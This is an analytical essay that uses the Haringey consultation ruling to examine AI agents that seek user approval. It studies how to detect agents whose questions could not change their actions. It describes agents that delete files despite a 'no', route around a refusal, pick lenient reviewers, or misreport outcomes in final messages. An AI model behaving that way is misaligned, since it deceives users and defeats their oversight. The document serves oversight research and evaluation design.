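### The alternatives Haringey left out

The UK Supreme Court endorsed the Gunning requirements in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). The case concerned relief from council tax, a local tax on homes. Until April 2013, central government refunded councils for the relief they gave to poorer households. It then cut this funding by about 10% and required each council to design its own scheme, after consulting the people likely to have an interest in it.

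Haringey, in north London, expected a shortfall of up to £5.7 million and proposed to cover it by cutting relief for working-age claimants by about a fifth. In July 2012, officials had told the council's leaders that the council could absorb the loss instead, but recommended against this because it would mean cutting services. The leaders accepted the recommendation, and the consultation opened in August.

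The council delivered a letter and questionnaire to all 36,000 households that received the relief. It told them that the loss of funding "means that" they would get less help. It did not mention that it could instead have raised council tax, cut services or used some of its reserves, which stood at £76.8 million that March. The main questions were whether all claimants of working age should lose equally, or whether Haringey should protect some groups and take more from the rest.

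Paul Nicolson, a clergyman who campaigned against poverty, wrote to oppose the reduction itself. The council replied that it was unclear which group he wanted to protect and how the council should then make up the money. Nicolson pointed out that other councils were absorbing the loss and added, "There is no consultation taking place about that central issue." The only place for this objection on the questionnaire was a box for other comments.

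Haringey received 1,287 responses, and only about 20 suggested another way to find the money. Two lower courts ruled the consultation lawful, reasoning that people could have worked out the alternatives for themselves, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously declared it unlawful. Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, said that even if people could guess the alternatives, they couldn't know why Haringey had rejected them, and that the council's documents implied such options were irrelevant.

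Birmingham's council had shown that a fair consultation would have been easy. It also proposed to reduce relief, but it explained in its consultation document that it could keep the old level of support by raising council tax by about 4.4%, cutting services, or doing some of each. It described the pressures already on its budget and asked people which option they would choose if they wanted the council to contribute more.

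Partly because of the replies to its consultation, Haringey council decided that disabled people would keep their existing level of relief. Different replies might well have led to a different scheme. But in the questionnaire, the council asked people only how to share out the loss among claimants, not whether claimants should bear it at all.

An agent can do the same thing without concern for its reputation. If it asks whether to delete the old configuration files or archive them, the user hasn't had a chance to say that the files should stay where they are, even if the agent follows the answer. The agent may have left out that option deliberately, or it may have listed only the options it was considering.

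The judges gave somewhat different reasons. Lord Wilson relied on fairness, especially because the council was taking an existing benefit from its poorest residents. Lord Reed thought the purpose of this particular law was to let the public take part in the decision, and that people needed an outline of the realistic alternatives to do so. Neither said that every consultation must list the options an authority has rejected. Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site, reports that a judge stressed this limit a few months later, when a resident argued that Trafford's council should have asked about council tax and reserves.

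The ruling did little to help the residents who had brought the case. The scheme was already in its second year, and the court declined to order a new consultation because that would have been disproportionate.

### A preference is not a closed mind

Haringey was allowed to have a favourite option. English law lets an authority consult on a proposal it already prefers, as long as it doesn't have a closed mind. In the notation used earlier, a strong preference means *p*(*a*) is high for replies that would leave the proposal in place. A closed mind means *d*(*a*), what the authority does after reply *a*, is the same for every reply. A council can be 95% sure it will adopt its plan and still be ready to drop it if someone finds a serious flaw. The Localism Act 2011 similarly prevents courts from treating councillors as having closed minds just because they had previously indicated a view.

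There are good reasons to let an authority favour one option when it consults. People can criticise a definite plan more usefully than a list of possibilities, and an authority can't give reasons for a proposal it hasn't formed. Officials who have studied a problem for months will usually favour some solution. If the law required them to appear neutral, they would have to hide the reasoning that people need to challenge.

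The cases Lord Wilson discusses show where the limits are. In Gateshead, parents challenged a council that wanted to replace school sixth forms with separate colleges because the birth rate was falling. They lost because the council had made the other options clear. The Royal Brompton Hospital lost a similar case after an advisory body proposed concentrating children's heart surgery at two other London hospitals. The body had made clear that people could argue for the Royal Brompton. The government, however, acted unlawfully when it consulted on expanding airports in south-east England and offered options at Heathrow, Stansted and the Thames estuary but not Gatwick.

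These rules apply fairly directly to agents. An agent can recommend deleting the old files and expect its user to agree, as long as it mentions the option of keeping them and would follow a refusal. It is easier to check whether an agent would follow a refusal than whether a council would, because a researcher can rerun the agent with a different reply, while a judge can only infer from the documents and the timing what a council would have done.

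### Rules that require people to ask

A duty to consult can produce consultations for show. If the law requires a minister to ask before acting, a minister who has already decided must either hold an empty consultation or break the law. The UK government made this part of its case for change in 2026, when *Rewiring the State* (2026), a Cabinet statement, included a plan to consider repealing "performative" duties to consult. Three senior members of the government told all ministers in a letter that September, *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), that there was no general duty to consult and that ministers should normally decide and act.

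The accompanying UK government press release, *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*, complained that consultations had "outsourced accountability" to outsiders. It said that existing laws contained about 7,000 duties to consult, and that the government had asked the public three times between 2019 and 2023 about making cat owners microchip their pets. These examples are better evidence of delay than of pretence, since ministers may have asked three times because they were reluctant to decide, not because they had already decided.

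Jones agrees that legal duties make empty consultations more likely, but he separates authorities that have no intention of being influenced from those that only look that way because they made a procedural mistake. Repealing a duty would stop the first kind from pretending, but it would also remove a protection from people the authority might otherwise have had to hear. Haringey's residents won because Parliament had required the council to consult them. Without that duty, the council could probably have reduced their relief without asking them, which would have been more honest but would have given them less to challenge.

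Companies face the same choice when they decide which of an agent's actions need approval. If every action needs it, the agent will ask many questions whose answers nobody considers. If none does, the user loses the chance to stop the agent, though the log will at least show that it acted alone.

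## What being asked does to the person who answers

A company that makes its agent ask before acting usually hopes the user will check the action. But people who have answered an agent's questions may look less closely at what it does next, and they can be blamed if something goes wrong because their answers are on record.

### Accepting more mistakes after answering questions

*Is That Clear?* reports an online experiment in which 180 people each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. The assistant responded immediately to half of them and first asked the other half two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers.

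A brief on the screen listed the requirements for each decision. Each person received three responses, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. In one faulty response, the assistant had asked whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves. It respected the answer but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the brief required installation within one week. People could have found the mistake by comparing the response with the brief.

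| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where the person named the mistake | 38% | 30% |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. Acceptance rose by about as much for correct responses as for faulty ones. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any response, without making them much worse at telling correct responses from faulty ones. Some of the increase was reasonable, since a response that followed people's preferences gave them less to change. Requests for a different option as a matter of taste fell from 19% of responses to 11%.

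Two thirds of the responses in the experiment were faulty. If only 5% were faulty, people would accept about 140 more correct responses and six or seven more faulty ones out of every 1,000, which may be a good trade when mistakes are easy to correct.

People were especially likely to miss mistakes on topics they had just discussed, apparently because they treated those topics as settled. Among those who answered questions, 60% accepted a response whose mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Similarly, a user who has just told an agent what to name a new configuration file may not notice that the agent has put it in the wrong folder.

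The people who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups. Researchers who surveyed users only about their trust in an agent could therefore miss the effect.

People who only suspected a mistake left the faulty paragraph unchanged almost as often as people who noticed nothing (90% versus 92% of the time). Those who said afterwards that they had noticed the mistake left it unchanged 24% of the time.

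### The missing condition

The researchers had a language model draft three questions for each topic and kept the one they rated most likely to bring out a preference that mattered. Participants rated the questions at about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and the assistant used their answers. The experiment therefore shows that people check less after useful questions and a tailored response. It doesn't show that empty questions have the same effect, and, as the researchers acknowledge, it can't separate the effect of being consulted from the effect of getting what one asked for.

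A third group could separate the two. The assistant would ask these people the same questions, discard their answers and choose between the options at random, as it already did for the people it asked nothing. With two questions, a quarter of the responses would match both answers by chance. The rest would be hard to interpret, because people who notice that the assistant ignored their answers may become more suspicious.

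The useful comparison is between that lucky quarter and the people in the no-question group whose response happened to suit them. The researchers could identify the people in the no-question group by asking about their preferences at the end. Both groups would have suitable responses, but the assistant would have consulted only the lucky quarter. If that quarter still checked less, the consultation would be the likely cause. Their situation is also very close to that of a user in a performative consultation, who gets the result they asked for and cannot tell that the agent ignored their answer.

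### Approving by habit

A user may see dozens of permission prompts in a day, each for an action the agent has already proposed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's figure in August 2026 was 97%. The two figures may not be comparable, so they don't show that users became less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Testing whether people read the prompts requires planting a command they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

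The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. Low stakes alone wouldn't explain why the refusal rate fell during a session, though bored testers may tire faster than people protecting their own work.

There is also some evidence of habituation over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

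Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. They argue that the drop in comments suggests less careful inspection, but the drop is weak evidence because a reviewer who rightly approves better code also has less to comment on.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges.

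Some users may also be replacing one kind of oversight with another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

People refuse more often when a larger share of the requests is questionable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. Participants who had to decide on every action refused about 60% of those seven.

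Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its instructions, they approved two thirds, including 24 of the 56 actions that the same people had earlier said it should never take. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups, so an agent can get a "yes" to something its user had ruled out without the user feeling less in control.

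### What an approval proves

If 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous and its user approves 97% of the safe ones, the strength of an approval as evidence that a command is safe depends on the share of dangerous commands the user would refuse. The middle two rows of the table use the refusal rates from Anthropic's experiment.

| Who approves the command | Dangerous commands refused | Chance that an approved command is dangerous |
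|---|---|---|
| Someone who never reads the prompts | 0% | 1.00% |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.98% |
| An average tester | 13.6% | 0.89% |
| A careful reviewer | 90% | 0.10% |

An average tester's approval hardly changes the chance that a command is dangerous, while a refusal raises it from 1% to about 4.4%. The approval still shows that the user could have stopped the command and didn't, and it may give the agent permission, but it is poor evidence that the command was safe or that anyone thought about it.

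Defenders of prompts can reply that a rare refusal can justify all the wasted clicks. This is a good argument for keeping a prompt, but it doesn't mean that people checked the other requests before approving them.

The argument also depends on what else could catch the mistake. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11%. The testers refused only six of those 116, so adding their review to the automated check would have reduced the misses only to 110.

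A prompt is easier to justify if users see few of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled reviewers who tire with each request and found that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. The result comes from a model, not from observing people, but it fits the testers' falling refusal rate. Anthropic says that its automated check shouldn't replace careful human review of critical systems.

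### Hiding a decision behind someone else

An approval that is almost worthless as a check can still shift the blame. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) describes a department chair who wants to abolish phlogiston studies, a made-up field named after a substance that chemists once believed in. She has the authority to do this alone but wants to avoid her colleagues' anger, so she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the same thing. When colleagues complain, she says that the committee decided.

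In their definition, a person launders their agency if:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They give another person, process or thing a causal role in it.
3. They imply that this other party has qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This hides how far they caused the outcome themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happened.

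The chair meets all five conditions. According to Rubel and colleagues, the most serious wrong is that she avoids having to explain herself. Her colleagues will ask why the committee abolished the subject, when they should ask why she wanted it abolished.

The fifth condition matters because innocent delegation can look much the same. Suppose another chair also wants to abolish the subject and knows that any committee would agree, because nearly everyone in the department does. She sets up a committee anyway because she believes in shared decisions. She can predict the result just as well, but she only has to explain why she let a committee choose.

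This definition covers performative consultation, but it also covers the first chair, who does exactly what her committee says, like the child who chose which parent to ask and then obeyed.

A Wisconsin court case shows how to consult a source without using it to avoid responsibility for a decision. A judge saw a computer-generated risk score before sentencing Eric Loomis. The state's supreme court accepted this because the judge had also given independent reasons. It ruled that such scores couldn't determine a sentence, so judges still had to explain their decisions. By the same standard, an agent that deletes something should log its reason as well as the user's approval.

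### Whether an agent has any agency to launder

One objection to applying this to AI agents is that the first condition requires a moral agent. Rubel and colleagues say it makes no sense to resent or admire an autopilot. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that organisations can never assume an AI system has moral agency, and so must assign all responsibility to people. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) adds that rules which treat AI agents as deciding or understanding assign some of the accountability to a subject that doesn't exist.

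On this view, saying that "the agent laundered its decision" could itself help a company avoid blame. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that designers and operators might point to an agent's autonomy to escape liability. Rubel and colleagues give the example of an AI toy that injures a child. If the manufacturer said that machine learning was too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the injury, it would be laundering its own agency.

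The objection is right about blame, but an exchange can make a decision look like the user's even if nobody can blame the agent. If the agent bears no responsibility, the user's "yes" draws attention away from the company that built or deployed the agent. Under Rubel and colleagues' definition, the company would then be the launderer, and the user would play the committee's part.

If a company never checked whether its agent obeys a refusal, it is a weak excuse to say that training produced this behaviour by accident, because the company could reasonably have found out. Rubel and colleagues consider a similar defence from Facebook, whose automated advertising system let advertisers target people by anti-Semitic categories. They argue that a company's responsibility depends on what it could reasonably have found out, as well as on what it knew.

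### Who answers for an approved command

Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer's database after the user approves the command, and the company replies that the user authorised it. The company is responsible for how its product behaves, and its prompt made the user part of the cause. Citing the approval implies that the user reviewed the command. If the company knows that users rarely refuse even dangerous commands and doesn't mention this, its position is much like the first chair's. If it tells customers how few dangerous commands users refuse and explains why its agent proposed the deletion, its position is closer to the second chair's.

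Anthropic was open about the problem, publishing its approval figures and changing the default. But a company can hide its own choices by blaming an automated check just as effectively as by blaming the user's approval.

The user may end up in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Agentic AI* (2025) explains this as wrongly holding a person accountable for a system they had little real control over. *A Moral Agency Framework* distinguishes such people from those who are properly responsible, who have discretion as well as a fear of punishment.

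Users who click through prompts bear some blame, since a "no" would have stopped the command. But they didn't decide how many prompts to show or what information to leave out. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. A user's carelessness doesn't make the company less responsible, because both can be at fault for the same deletion.

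A system can also treat an approval as covering more than the user agreed to. Claude Code's automated check uses the user's messages to determine what they have authorised. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. Sometimes this was the user's approval of an earlier, similar action. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as lasting preferences, partly because they may reflect fatigue.

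## How to tell whether a consultation could have changed anything

Suppose two coding agents each merge a project's configuration files and ask, "The old configuration files are no longer needed, so shall I delete them?" Both users say yes, and both agents delete the files. If the users had said no, Agent A would have kept the files, but Agent B would have deleted them anyway. The two logs are identical, so reading them can't reveal this difference. Detecting it requires a forecast recorded before the question, a rerun with a different reply, or possibly an examination of the model's activations. Reading the log is still worth doing first, because it takes little effort and can expose badly conducted consultations.

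### Checks on the transcript

A reader can check four things in a transcript, each related to one or more of the Gunning requirements for a fair consultation.

| Check | Related requirement | Result for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Did the work start before the reply? | Consult at a formative stage and allow time to respond | No. Each agent waited for the "yes". |
| Did the agent offer alternatives? | Give people enough to consider the proposal intelligently | No. Neither agent mentioned keeping or archiving the files. |
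| Was the question neutral? | Give people enough to consider the proposal intelligently | No. Each agent asserted that nobody needed the files. |
| Was the answer already in the context? | Take replies conscientiously into account | No. The task didn't mention removing anything. |

The last match is the loosest, but a task description is in effect a reply given in advance. An agent that asks for information already in the description hasn't taken that reply into account.

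Both agents asked the question equally badly, failing on alternatives and neutrality, but agent A would have obeyed a refusal.

These checks also take some judgement. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on whether a user had raised a requirement than on whether the agent had met it. When a user only hinted at an answer, it can be hard to decide whether the agent already had it.

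Refusals are the most informative part of a log. If users approve 97% of requests, an agent that goes ahead whatever the reply will still appear to obey 97% of the time. A reader with little time can therefore skip the approvals and check what the agent did after each "no", including whether it did the refused thing in another way. An agent that asks only when it expects approval may have no refusals in its log.

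### Forecasts recorded before asking

An agent can be made to write down, before it asks, how likely it thinks each answer is and what it will do after each one. The user shouldn't see this until after replying, because a statement like "I expect you to say yes" is leading.

For the configuration files, agent A might record a 95% chance that the answer is "yes", in which case it will delete them, and a 5% chance that it is "no", in which case it will keep them. By that estimate, the answer has a 5% chance of changing the agent's default action. If the agent records the same action for every answer, that chance is zero, and by its own record the question can't affect what it does.

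The probabilities and the plans need separate scores. A standard score for a probability is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the agent gave to the answer it received, and lower is better. An agent that forecasts a yes at 95% scores 0.07 if the user says yes and 4.32 if the user says no. The average over many questions shows whether the agent's forecasts are trustworthy. To score the plans, a reader checks whether the agent did what it had planned for the answer it received.

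This leaves the plans for all the other answers untested. Agent B can write "keep the files" next to "no" and will rarely have to act on it. If each user has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 36% chance of no refusals in 20 consultations.

Forecasts are useful for measurement, but training an agent by rewarding accurate ones would also backfire. If the agent's probabilities are right, its average score on a question equals the question's entropy, which is 0.286 bits here. The agent could get the best possible score, zero, by asking only questions whose answers it already knows or by wording questions so that the answer is certain.

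The agent may also be wrong about its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between these predictions and the models' behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Models seem to describe what AI assistants usually do, with a bias in their own favour. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

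"I would respect a refusal" is the kind of flattering, generic statement that these results give reason to distrust. Still, planning the next step is easier than predicting a rate across many situations, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. Models' explanations of their decisions helped other models predict their behaviour, correcting about a third of the wrong predictions in the best cases. Writing a plan down may also make an agent more likely to follow it, because the plan stays in the text the agent is continuing. That effect would be welcome, but the recorded forecasts would then describe only agents that have to record them.

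A stated plan can at least be tested. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models name an edit to the input that would change their prediction, then made the edit and checked whether the prediction flipped. A similar test here would give the agent the answer it didn't expect and check whether it follows its stated plan.

### The answer-swap test

The test needs a copy of the agent and its files that researchers can restore and rerun:

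1. Save everything at the moment just before the reply arrives.
2. Decide what will count as a change of action. Here it is whether the old files still exist when the agent finishes.
3. Continue several times with the original reply, to find out how much the agent's behaviour varies by chance.
4. Restore the saved copy and continue with a different answer, one that ought to change the action.
5. Do the same with two controls, a paraphrase of the original answer and an irrelevant answer.
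6. Compare how often the action changed in each condition.

| Reply | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Yes, go ahead." | Deletes | Deletes |
| Paraphrase: "Sure, remove them." | Deletes | Deletes |
| Swap: "No, keep them." | Keeps the files | Deletes |
| Irrelevant: "The office closes at six." | Asks again | Deletes |

The paraphrase shows whether the agent is reacting to the answer's wording. If the action changes in 30% of swaps and 20% of paraphrases, only about 10 percentage points are due to the answer's meaning. The irrelevant reply shows whether the agent treats any message as permission.

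In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that receives a message from a helper agent before answering a question. Researchers often estimate how much such messages could help by counting a question as correct if the agent gets it right either with or without the message. Li and colleagues replaced the messages with irrelevant inputs, such as a message written for a different question, matched to change answers as often as the real messages did. These inputs reproduced about three quarters of the apparent gain. Such controls matter because an agent's answer can change after a message even when the content made no difference.

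The arithmetic is simple. If the agent's true rate of change is *r*, the chance of seeing no change in *n* independent swaps is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If the agent changed its action in 5% of swaps (*r* = 0.05), the chance of seeing no change in 60 swaps (*n* = 60) would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 0.046. The chance is lower for any larger *r*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* that makes this chance exactly 0.05, which is 4.9% here, or roughly 3/*n*. One change in 60 swaps raises the limit to about 7.7%, and getting it down to 1% takes 299 swaps without a change.

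Li and colleagues use the same formula with a stricter standard. They let an agent skip messages only if the chance of seeing so few changes would be at most 1 in 1,000 when the true change rate is 5% or more. If no changes occur, meeting this standard requires 135 trials.

The calculation can also provide evidence that an agent usually obeys refusals. If agent A keeps the files after all 60 refusals, it probably ignores fewer than 5% of refusals in general. For deletions with no backup, 5% may still be far too many.

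The swaps must be independent and cover the cases the conclusion is about. Rerunning one conversation 60 times shows only what the agent does in that conversation, so supporting a claim about how it treats its users takes 60 different consultations.

The swapped answer also has to be believable. If a user has just explained at length why the files must be deleted, an agent may reasonably question a "no". *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found in related tests that the measured effect depended on how researchers constructed the altered cases. A study should therefore report its swapped answers and try more than one kind.

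### What happens when researchers alter a reply

The closest large experiment, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered replies from tools instead of users. Agents adopted plausible but false search results 68.0% of the time. When the false answer belonged to an unrelated question, they gave it only 12.6% of the time. The gap between the first rate and this control shows that the agents were responding to what the results said.

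When a model had answered a question correctly without searching, the plausible false result replaced the right answer in 56.4% of cases. For four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, the figure was between 33% and 40%.

This is good evidence that tool calls are often not performative, but it is weak evidence about requests for approval. A search result gives the agent a fact it needs to finish its task, whereas a refusal stops it from finishing, so an agent trained to complete tasks might treat the two very differently.

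Another approach is to remove the reply. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, take the action that followed a reply and ask how likely the model was to produce it with the real reply, and with the placeholder "No information found" instead. If *h* is the conversation so far, *o* the reply, and *y*₁ to *y*_L the tokens of the next action, the score is

*r* = (1/*L*) Σ [log *P*(*y*ₖ | *h*, *o*, earlier tokens) − log *P*(*y*ₖ | *h*, placeholder, earlier tokens)]

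We can treat the deletion as a single token with a probability of 0.98 after "yes". If its probability after the placeholder is 0.97, the score is ln(0.98/0.97), or about 0.01, and the reply made almost no difference. If the probability after the placeholder is 0.05, the score is about 3.

Kong and colleagues prove that the average score equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, which measures how much one reveals about the other. (The proof compares the real reply with an average over all possible replies, and the placeholder stands in for that average.) Mutual information is zero for agent B. But it can't exceed the uncertainty in the reply, which is at most 0.19 bits per request if the user approves 97% of requests. Agent A would therefore score low too, even though it obeys every refusal. The swap test avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the replies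 and can make half of them refusals.

Removing a reply also differs from reversing it. An agent might treat silence as consent and still stop at a "no".

Kong and colleagues use the score as a training reward. Unlike the rewards for clarifying questions described earlier, it depends on whether the agent used the answer. Agents trained this way did 14% to 16% better than agents trained with comparable methods. Agents may still be able to game the reward, because it covers the wording of the next action. "You said yes, so I'm deleting them" is a more likely sentence after a "yes" than after a placeholder, even if the agent was going to delete them anyway. The researchers report that high scores were concentrated on steps that mattered to the task.

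### How far models take up feedback

Models often make the change a user asks for, but they would sometimes have made it without being asked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models improve flawed responses with and without feedback on what was wrong. On artificially damaged responses, a large model fixed the problem 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without it, so someone who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate the effect of the feedback. On the same responses, feedback raised a small model's rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. On naturally occurring problems, it raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89%.

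Conversely, models sometimes fail to change a wrong answer after being corrected. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten chances to correct wrong answers, with feedback from a second model that knew the solutions. On a set of competition maths problems, even the best models scored 15 to 25 percentage points lower than they would have if they had fully used the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told these were wrong. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and some of the failures may have occurred because the models couldn't work out how to use a correction, which looks much like ignoring it.

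Newer agents also sometimes ask a good question and then fail to use the reply. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) scored the two skills separately on web research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92.0% for its questions and 88.3% for making progress after asking them, while MiniMax M2.7 scored 78.6% and 60.7%. In *PersonaCUABench*, when agents asked about a requirement the user had left out, they went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on tasks that change something on a website.

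Agents sometimes fail to use a reply because they never saw all of it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that run a chemistry simulator, whose reports can be hundreds of thousands of characters long. When the software saved tool results to files instead of showing them in full, the agents computed the right value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. A researcher should check that an agent read a reply before concluding that the agent disregarded it.

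### What probes can add

A probe of the agent's activations could predict, just before the user replies, whether the agent will delete the files. But a confident prediction may reflect the agent's expectation of a "yes" instead of a fixed decision. Agent A also expects a "yes" and will delete the files after one, so its activations may point to deletion just as strongly as agent B's.

Early signals can also be wrong. In the experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues, the predicted decision about a tool call sometimes changed during the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found that, on graduate-level science questions, probes at first predicted a model's final answer with close to chance accuracy and improved only as the reasoning went on.

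A probe is more useful when combined with a swap. If the predicted chance of deletion falls sharply when the user says no, the reply has evidently affected the agent. If the prediction stays high while the agent writes that it will leave the files alone, a researcher should watch for another attempt to delete them. Probes could also help researchers choose which of thousands of consultations to give a full swap test. Using probes requires access to the model's activations, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

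### False alarms and misses

Transcript checks will raise many false alarms if performative consultations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 consultations are performative, and the checks flag 18 of them along with a fifth of the other 980. Only about 8% of the 214 flags would be correct. A flag alone is therefore not enough to justify accusing an agent, but running swap tests on the 214 flagged consultations is much less work than running them on all 1,000.

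Requests for consent are the questions most likely to be wrongly flagged as unable to change anything. The agent can predict the reply, the forecast shows a small chance of any change, and the log contains mostly approvals. The agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked mostly to confirm when users had requested a review, and counting known-answer questions would penalize them for it. Double-checks look just as suspicious. Swapping in a different reply shows that both kinds of question could have changed something, provided the agent stops when told "no" or acts on an error the reply points out.

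Swapping the answer can also make a real question look pointless. Suppose the agent asks when the user needs the merged file, hears "Friday", and finishes that same afternoon. Changing the reply to "Thursday" would rightly make no difference, so the researcher has to swap in an answer that would change what a sensible agent does, such as "ten minutes from now". Similarly, if two colleagues both say to keep the files, the agent should still keep them when only one reply is changed to "delete them", so the researcher has to change both.

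Requests for facts and requests for permission also need different standards. An agent is right to keep its answer after reading a false search result, but wrong to keep its plan after the user refuses permission, even if it has good reasons to think the user is mistaken.

The test can also miss a performative consultation. An agent might respond to "no" by renaming the files before deleting them, or by moving them to a temporary folder that empties overnight. If the researcher counts any difference in behaviour as a change, the agent passes even though the files still get deleted. Step 2 therefore defines the outcome in advance. The researcher should check for that outcome after the agent has finished, and in this case should wait until the next morning.

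A researcher who swaps only the answers the agent offered will miss a consultation like Haringey's. An agent that asks "delete or archive?" may follow either answer, so the researcher should also try "leave them where they are". Changing the reply won't expose an agent that chose its reviewer because of the answer it expected. To detect that, the researcher has to change what the agent knows about the reviewers, for instance by exchanging their past approval rates, and see whether it now asks someone else.

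### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard questions with no expected gain | Redundant questions | Agents that ignore the remaining replies | Losing a useful check or a request for consent |
| State an assumption instead of asking | A false appearance of consultation | Wrong assumptions that nobody notices | The user has to object, perhaps too late |
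| Word questions neutrally | Approvals produced by the phrasing | Agents that ignore a "no" | Longer questions and more effort to answer |
| Let someone else choose the reviewer | Shopping for a lenient reviewer | Slanted requests | Delay, and reviewers who may know less |
| Record who decided | Blaming the user for the agent's choice | The bad decision itself | Storage, privacy and time to read the record |

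Discarding questions is the best-supported approach. The simplest way to do it is to instruct the model, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does, not to repeat questions or ask for data that tools can retrieve. Training can go further, as in *Asking What Matters*, where a small model matched GPT-5's results with 41% fewer questions. With the message-skipping method in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, a system bypassed its verifier, an agent that checks answers, on 39.9% of questions and kept 12.55 of the 12.80 percentage points of accuracy that the verifier added.

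Asking fewer questions also reduces interruptions, delays, and the drop in scrutiny that *Is That Clear?* observed after people had answered some questions. But a filter based on expected gain would discard the request to borrow a friend's car, so it should never apply to requests for consent.

Making agents ask more questions can lower their performance. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before every *PersonaCUABench* task, its average completion of the simulated users' requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. On website actions with complete instructions, it fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered the unnecessary questions with new constraints.

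Stating an assumption instead of asking suits actions that are easy to undo. "I've left the old files in place, and you can delete them if you don't need them" takes the user no time to answer and makes clear that the agent decided. It would be a poor way to tell the user about a deletion, which can be hard to reverse.

An agent can word a question neutrally and still recommend an option, as long as it gives the others equal prominence. The user will take longer to answer such a question than to click "yes", and when the action is irreversible, that extra time is part of the reason to word the question this way.

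Assigning reviewers by rule or at random removes the agent's choice, but a random reviewer may not know that the backup script exists. A rule that names the person responsible for the affected system avoids this, at the price of waiting for that person. (The counterfactual remedy described earlier, which fixes in advance whose answer counts, has the same aim.)

Separate software, not the agent, should keep the record of a consultation. Among the *PersonaCUABench* runs that lost points, the agent's final message misreported the outcome in 45% of information tasks and 26% of website actions. The log should show who proposed the action, which options the user saw, how long the user took to reply, every refusal, and what happened next. An entry containing only "user approved" would make it easier to blame the user.

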